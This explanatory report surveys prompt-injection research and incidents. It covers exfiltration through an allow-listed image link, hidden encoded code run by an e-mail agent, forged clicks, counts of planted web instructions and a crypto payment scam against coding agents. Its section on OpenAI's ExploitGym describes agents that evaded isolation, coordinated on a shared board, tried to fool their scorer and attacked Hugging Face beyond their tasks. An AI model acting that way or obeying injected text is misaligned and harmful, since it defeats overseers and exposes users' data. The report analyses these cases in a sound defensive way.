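Garby and colleagues found a second leak in the loop that restarts CaMeL after an error. The loop is outside the interpreter, so nothing tracks what each failure reveals, and repeated runs could leak a secret one bit at a time. Multi-CaMeL doesn't retry failed programs, so it avoids this leak. Garby and colleagues also report that CaMeL's interpreter treats an untrusted value as trusted after a program inserts it into fixed text. This third fault could be more serious for a team, because multi-CaMeL has to detect when data is inserted into an instruction. No attack got through in multi-CaMeL's tests, which suggests that its interpreter catches the ordinary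 cases, but a benchmark can't show that it catches every case.

LLMbda, the programming language that Garby and colleagues designed, is meant to exclude such mistakes. A proof checker has verified that it satisfies a form of noninterference. Roughly, if two runs differ only in data that must stay hidden from an observer or must not influence a result, that result has the same probabilities in both, apart from differences in whether the program finishes. Multi-CaMeL doesn't meet this standard, because branch steering lets untrusted data change what the team visibly does. The LLMbda agent deliberately relaxes the standard whenever a program endorses a piece of data. Timing is another gap, because a program's running time can reveal confidential data even when the software tracks that data correctly (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025).

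### Work without a plan and teams without a top

Some requests can't be turned into a program in advance because the steps depend on the data. For example, an employee who says "deal with the complaints that came in overnight" expects the agent to work out the steps from the complaints. Costa and colleagues put 20 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks in this group, 16 of them in the banking and Slack suites. Such tasks may be more common in real work, since Wang and colleagues found that benchmarks tend to leave them out.

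Designers can allow such requests by relaxing the limits. Progent asks for approval when the agent needs a new permission, FIDES lets the planning model see a restricted answer, and LLMbda lets it endorse certain data in advance. Each exception gives untrusted text some influence over what the agent does next. For example, if the shop lets its agent issue any refund that a complaint justifies, someone who writes a false but believable complaint will get a refund.

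Multi-CaMeL's proof also assumes that the agents form a tree with a user at the top. In many teams, agents write to each other directly, share a memory or take turns in a group chat, and there may be no single person whose request counts as trusted. The worms that spread between separately owned agents exploit such connections. Peters-Gill and colleagues think their method could extend to an agent with several parents if it treated each new parent as the user of a fresh session. An agent that remembered earlier sessions would need further protection, because its memory might carry a stranger's text from one parent's job into the next.

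## What has been observed in deployed systems

Google searched the web for planted instructions and found many texts written to influence AI systems, but it did not report that any agent had obeyed one. AI News (2026) overstated this finding in April when it reported that public web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents" and attributed the warning to Google researchers.

News reports often fail to distinguish three kinds of evidence: attacks that researchers demonstrate on products people use, planted text that scans find, and losses that companies or victims confirm. A demonstration shows that an attack was possible, and planted text shows that somebody tried one. Only a confirmed loss shows that an attacker succeeded, and even then an investigator has to establish that injected text caused it.

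### Demonstrations against live products

Willison's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes an attack on an e-mail assistant. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, an instruction in one untrusted e-mail made the assistant send the contents of dozens of other e-mails, including financial, legal and medical messages, to a form the attacker controlled.

The data left through an image link. The product could load images only from a list of permitted sites, which code enforced and no injection could change. But the list included docs.google.com, which hosts Google Forms, and anyone can create a form there that stores data sent as part of a web address. The assistant therefore only had to produce an image link with the stolen text in its address, and the application sent the text when it tried to load the image. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and issued a fix.

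Another e-mail attack affected Manus, an agent that users can connect to their Gmail account. The security firm Salt Labs first sent it an e-mail with a hidden instruction. Manus told the user that the instruction was malicious, but Salt Labs concluded that the agent had started to follow it before a security mechanism intervened. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, the researchers then disguised a short piece of code in a rarely used encoding. Manus apparently ran the code on its server while trying to decode the text for display, and it warned the user only afterwards.

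Salt Labs used a harmless test statement to show that a stranger's e-mail could run code in the agent's environment, and did not steal anything. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding faults, and says the attack no longer works.

Two attacks on Anthropic's browser assistant, Claude in Chrome, show why demonstrations should be classified by cause. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes an injection hidden in an e-mail that led the assistant to run the attacker's code in the browser, allowing data theft and a full account takeover.

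The other attack used a forged click instead of injected text. In July 2026 the firm Manifold Security showed that any other extension in the same browser could forge a click on one of the assistant's nine built-in tasks. The assistant didn't check whether a person had clicked, so the other extension could make it read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. This happened silently if the user had allowed the assistant to act without asking. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, presents this as one of four July attacks with a shared flaw. But even a model that resisted every injection would have been exposed, because the forged click looked like a genuine request from the user. Developers' test scores for browser injections don't measure this kind of fault.

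The fixes for such flaws protect users from then on, but they don't show whether anyone had exploited the flaws before.

### Counting planted text on the web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched for planted instructions in the pages at 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, and found 27,860 matches. They rejected more than half of these because such phrases also appear in tutorials, code examples and news articles about prompt injection. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

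The researchers found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, two search services for internet-connected computers, bringing the total to 15,387. They searched these services directly for the phrases, so the extra cases broaden the collection but don't help estimate how common injections are.

The table shows what the texts were meant to achieve. Some had more than one aim, so the rows add up to more than the total.

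| Aim | Injections | Pages | Websites (hosts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or corrupt its output | 8,894 | 7,311 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 3,358 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 2,356 | 245 |
| Replace the task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 1,460 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 1,257 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | 10 |

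The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers instead of doing the task. Many other texts were defensive. Some site owners forbade the use of their pages for training, and others asked any AI system filling in a form to include a certain word so they could spot automated replies. These owners have no authority over a visitor's agent, but few people would call them attackers. Attempts at data theft made up less than 0.1% of the collection. Another 157 texts were attempts to make the system run commands, including some that would delete files or database tables.

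In the Common Crawl sample, the sites' own operators had placed 80.6% of the injections. Another 17.6% were in material that others had supplied for publication, such as job advertisements, and only 1.8% were in comments and other user posts. An injection that an outsider enters in the furniture shop's order form is most like this last group. But a scan of public pages can't find text in order databases or private inboxes, so the 1.8% doesn't measure how common such attacks are.

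About 87% of all the injections were invisible to human readers. Roughly half were in response headers, which a server sends with a page but a browser doesn't display. Of the affected Common Crawl pages for which the researchers could find a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection at that time.

### How many of the texts could have worked

Khodayari and colleagues selected 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four forms, which made 5,200 runs. The models followed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6%.

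| Form of the page | Injection followed | Run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page as displayed | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML source | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Khodayari and colleagues warn that the low rates for the longer forms may reflect failures rather than resistance, because some pages were too long for the models to process. But failures explain only a little of the overall difference, since leaving out the failed runs would raise the rate for HTML from 1.1% to about 1.4%, still well below the rate for plain text. They think plain text is riskier because it lacks the signs that an instruction was hidden, such as the code that makes it invisible on the page.

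The small open models followed 8% of the plain-text injections. The commercial models with private weights followed five injections in 800 runs across all four forms, and pointed out an injection in a quarter of the runs. In six runs across the study, a model identified the injection and obeyed it anyway.

The 1.6% does not measure how often injected pages would work against real agents. The sample counted each distinct text once, however many pages used it, and a model given plain text could not have followed an instruction in a header. The whole collection contained only 13 attempts at theft, so the experiment also provides little evidence about dangerous injections. The models had no tools, so obeying meant writing a strange summary. An agent with access to e-mail could do more damage, although its developer might also have added safeguards.

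### Google's search and the rise in malicious text

Google's threat intelligence staff searched for prompt injections in several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages. They looked for typical phrases, had Gemini judge whether each passage seemed out of place, and checked the results by hand. Most of what they found was pranks, advice on how to summarise a page, and attempts to promote a business or keep AI systems away. One site directed AI systems to a page that never finished loading.

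A few texts were meant to steal data or destroy files. These looked mostly like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025. Khodayari and colleagues likewise found that nearly all injections simply told the model to drop its task. Both searches therefore found mostly crude text, but they don't independently confirm each other, because both used the same archive and began with lists of well-known phrases, which would have missed a subtle injection.

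Google also reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It published no counts, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The increase suggests growing interest among attackers but isn't evidence of growing harm.

### A scam aimed at coding agents

Most of the planted text in these searches was a nuisance at worst, but some criminals do try to make money from agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports two such campaigns, which Zscaler, a company that sells protection against online attacks, described in July 2026. In both, the attackers manipulated search results so that agents would be more likely to find their pages. Agents may therefore encounter injected pages more often than the low share of such pages on the web would suggest.

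One page imitated the documentation of a programming library. Hidden text told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and explained how to pay the attacker in cryptocurrency. Zscaler built its own agent and tested it on the page with 26 models. The agent paid when running on four of them, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini.

The second page imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained instructions for agents to treat it as the authoritative site. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated it legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with. No model made that mistake when Zscaler also supplied the real site.

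The campaigns were real, but these attacks succeeded in a sandbox run by a company with a commercial interest in the threat. Agents in everyday use are not spread evenly across the 26 models tested, so four of 26 is not the share of those agents that would fail. Mascellino does not report any payments by customers' agents.

### Instagram accounts lost through a support tool

In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support tool, which could handle password resets. They requested a reset link for someone else's account and had it sent to their own e-mail address, which let them choose a new password. According to Enterprise Security Tech, accounts without two-factor authentication were especially vulnerable because the attackers could log in immediately after the reset. In a notice to the attorney general of Maine, Meta dated the breach to 17 April and its discovery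 of the flaw to 31 May.

Meta says the tool "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in separate code that failed to check whether the address belonged to the account's owner. Willison also thinks the case hardly counts as prompt injection, according to The Executive Brief's *Meta’s AI support agent bypassed SOC alerts*.

According to Meta, the attackers didn't need to plant text for an agent to find, or to override its developer's instructions. They asked for a service that the system offered, and the software didn't check whether they were entitled to it. The system was still a confused deputy, but the remedy is an ordinary check that compares two e-mail addresses. A model trained to resist injections would probably have sent the links too.

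To confirm that an injection caused a loss, an investigator would have to find the planted text, show that the agent read it, and connect the agent's next actions to the loss. This can be especially hard with coding agents and add-ons, because an add-on can contain both ordinary malware and instructions for the model, and either could have been used to steal a password.

An agent's commands may also look like its owner's normal work. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists flaws that Johann Rehberger disclosed in August 2025, including one that let injected text make the coding agent Amp run an attacker's commands. Someone who later examined the computer might see only that the owner's agent had run them. Tighter settings could block some of these commands, but AgentWorm's small survey of OpenClaw configurations found that hardly any owners had restricted what their agents could run.

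### The Hugging Face attack

Agents can also influence one another without any text from an outsider. In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software repository. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

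These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by the evaluation organisation METR. The message board began on 8 July, when an agent asked for help with a task that was impossible because of a fault in the test. Over the next five days, agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Many agents were looking for a way to fool the program that scored their work, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scoring program worked. They gained access to private database records and repositories.

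Wijk and colleagues conclude that the board played a "critical role". Agents used it to share discoveries, login details and attack methods, and to coordinate multi-step operations. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often delegated parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments traceable to that agent.

Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks. They joined because they expected it to help the group's efforts to cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

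The 90% figure covers only agents that had already found the board, many of which were already trying to cheat, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary agent would follow a message from an unknown sender. Most of the activity came from a single internal model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and some agents might have made the same choice without any encouragement. The incident helped inspire Wu and colleagues' epidemic model, but they acknowledge that the reports do not establish the complete causal chain.

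One reconstruction covers about 18,000 posts written on a public wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems. Some of these agents exchanged answers and ways around restrictions. OpenAI has acknowledged that agents used a public wiki as a message board.

Fortune (2026) notes that the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta all occurred during internal evaluations, not while agents were working for customers. The target of the Hugging Face attack was still a live company. For a defender, the main difference from prompt injection is that the messages came from other agents in the same test, so there was no hostile web page or e-mail to block.

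### What the public record leaves out

Companies don't notice or disclose every incident. Meta took more than six weeks to discover a flaw that let strangers change its users' passwords. A company whose agent quietly forwarded a price list might never find out, and if it did, it might have no legal duty to tell anyone.

A company that invites outsiders to investigate can still limit what they examine. OpenAI chose the dates for the METR investigation and could remove non-public information. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and the full extent of the security breach. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

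Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they knew their report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators. This affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, although they stand by their findings. In six days at OpenAI, they established what many of the agents did, but not how the agents came to behave that way. METR has called for broader investigations that would also trace such behaviour to its causes in training. The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

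Demonstrations have the opposite problem, because researchers have good reasons to publicise them. Rehberger released findings almost daily in August 2025, and Constantin counted four teams with new attacks in about ten days in July 2026. These clusters mainly reflect when researchers chose to publish, though a reader could mistake either for a wave of crime. Security companies also gain customers from alarming results. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covered reports from Google and the security company Forcepoint that appeared in the same week. The timing made planted text look like a sudden development, but most of the pages in Khodayari and colleagues' sample had contained it for at least a year.

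Scans can overstate the threat because they count harmless requests and failed attempts alongside serious attacks. But they also miss injections in images, in other languages, behind login pages, or on sites that show agents a different page from the one other visitors see. Khodayari and colleagues therefore describe their count as a lower bound on explicit text injections.

A more useful measure would be the share of real encounters with planted text in which an agent did something harmful. Only the companies and people who run agents have the records to estimate it. They would have to log what an agent read as well as what it did, and count the encounters where nothing went wrong.
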